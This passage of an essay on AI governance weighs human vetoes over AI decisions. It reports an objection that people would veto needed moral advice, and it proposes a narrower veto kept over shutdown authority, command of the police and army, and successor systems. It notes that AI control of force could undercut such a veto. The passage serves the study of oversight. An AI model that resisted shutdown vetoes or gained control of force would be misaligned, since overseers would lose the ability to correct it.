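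Human vetoes, by contrast, stop particular decisions while the AI system stays in place. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would veto the moral advice they most needed, for example about the suffering of wild animals, and that some decisions may come too fast for people to review. Both objections have some force against a veto over every decision. Such a veto also can't stop neglect, since there is no decision to block when a system fails to inspect a dam.

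A narrower veto would avoid much of this. People could let an AI system decide on water prices and pumping schedules, but keep a veto over any change to who can switch it off, who commands the police and army, and which system replaces it. Such changes are rare enough for people to review slowly, and an AI system with good intentions would lose little by waiting. The veto would still depend on force as well as law, because if AI systems already ran the police and army, the people who held the veto would need those same systems to enforce it.
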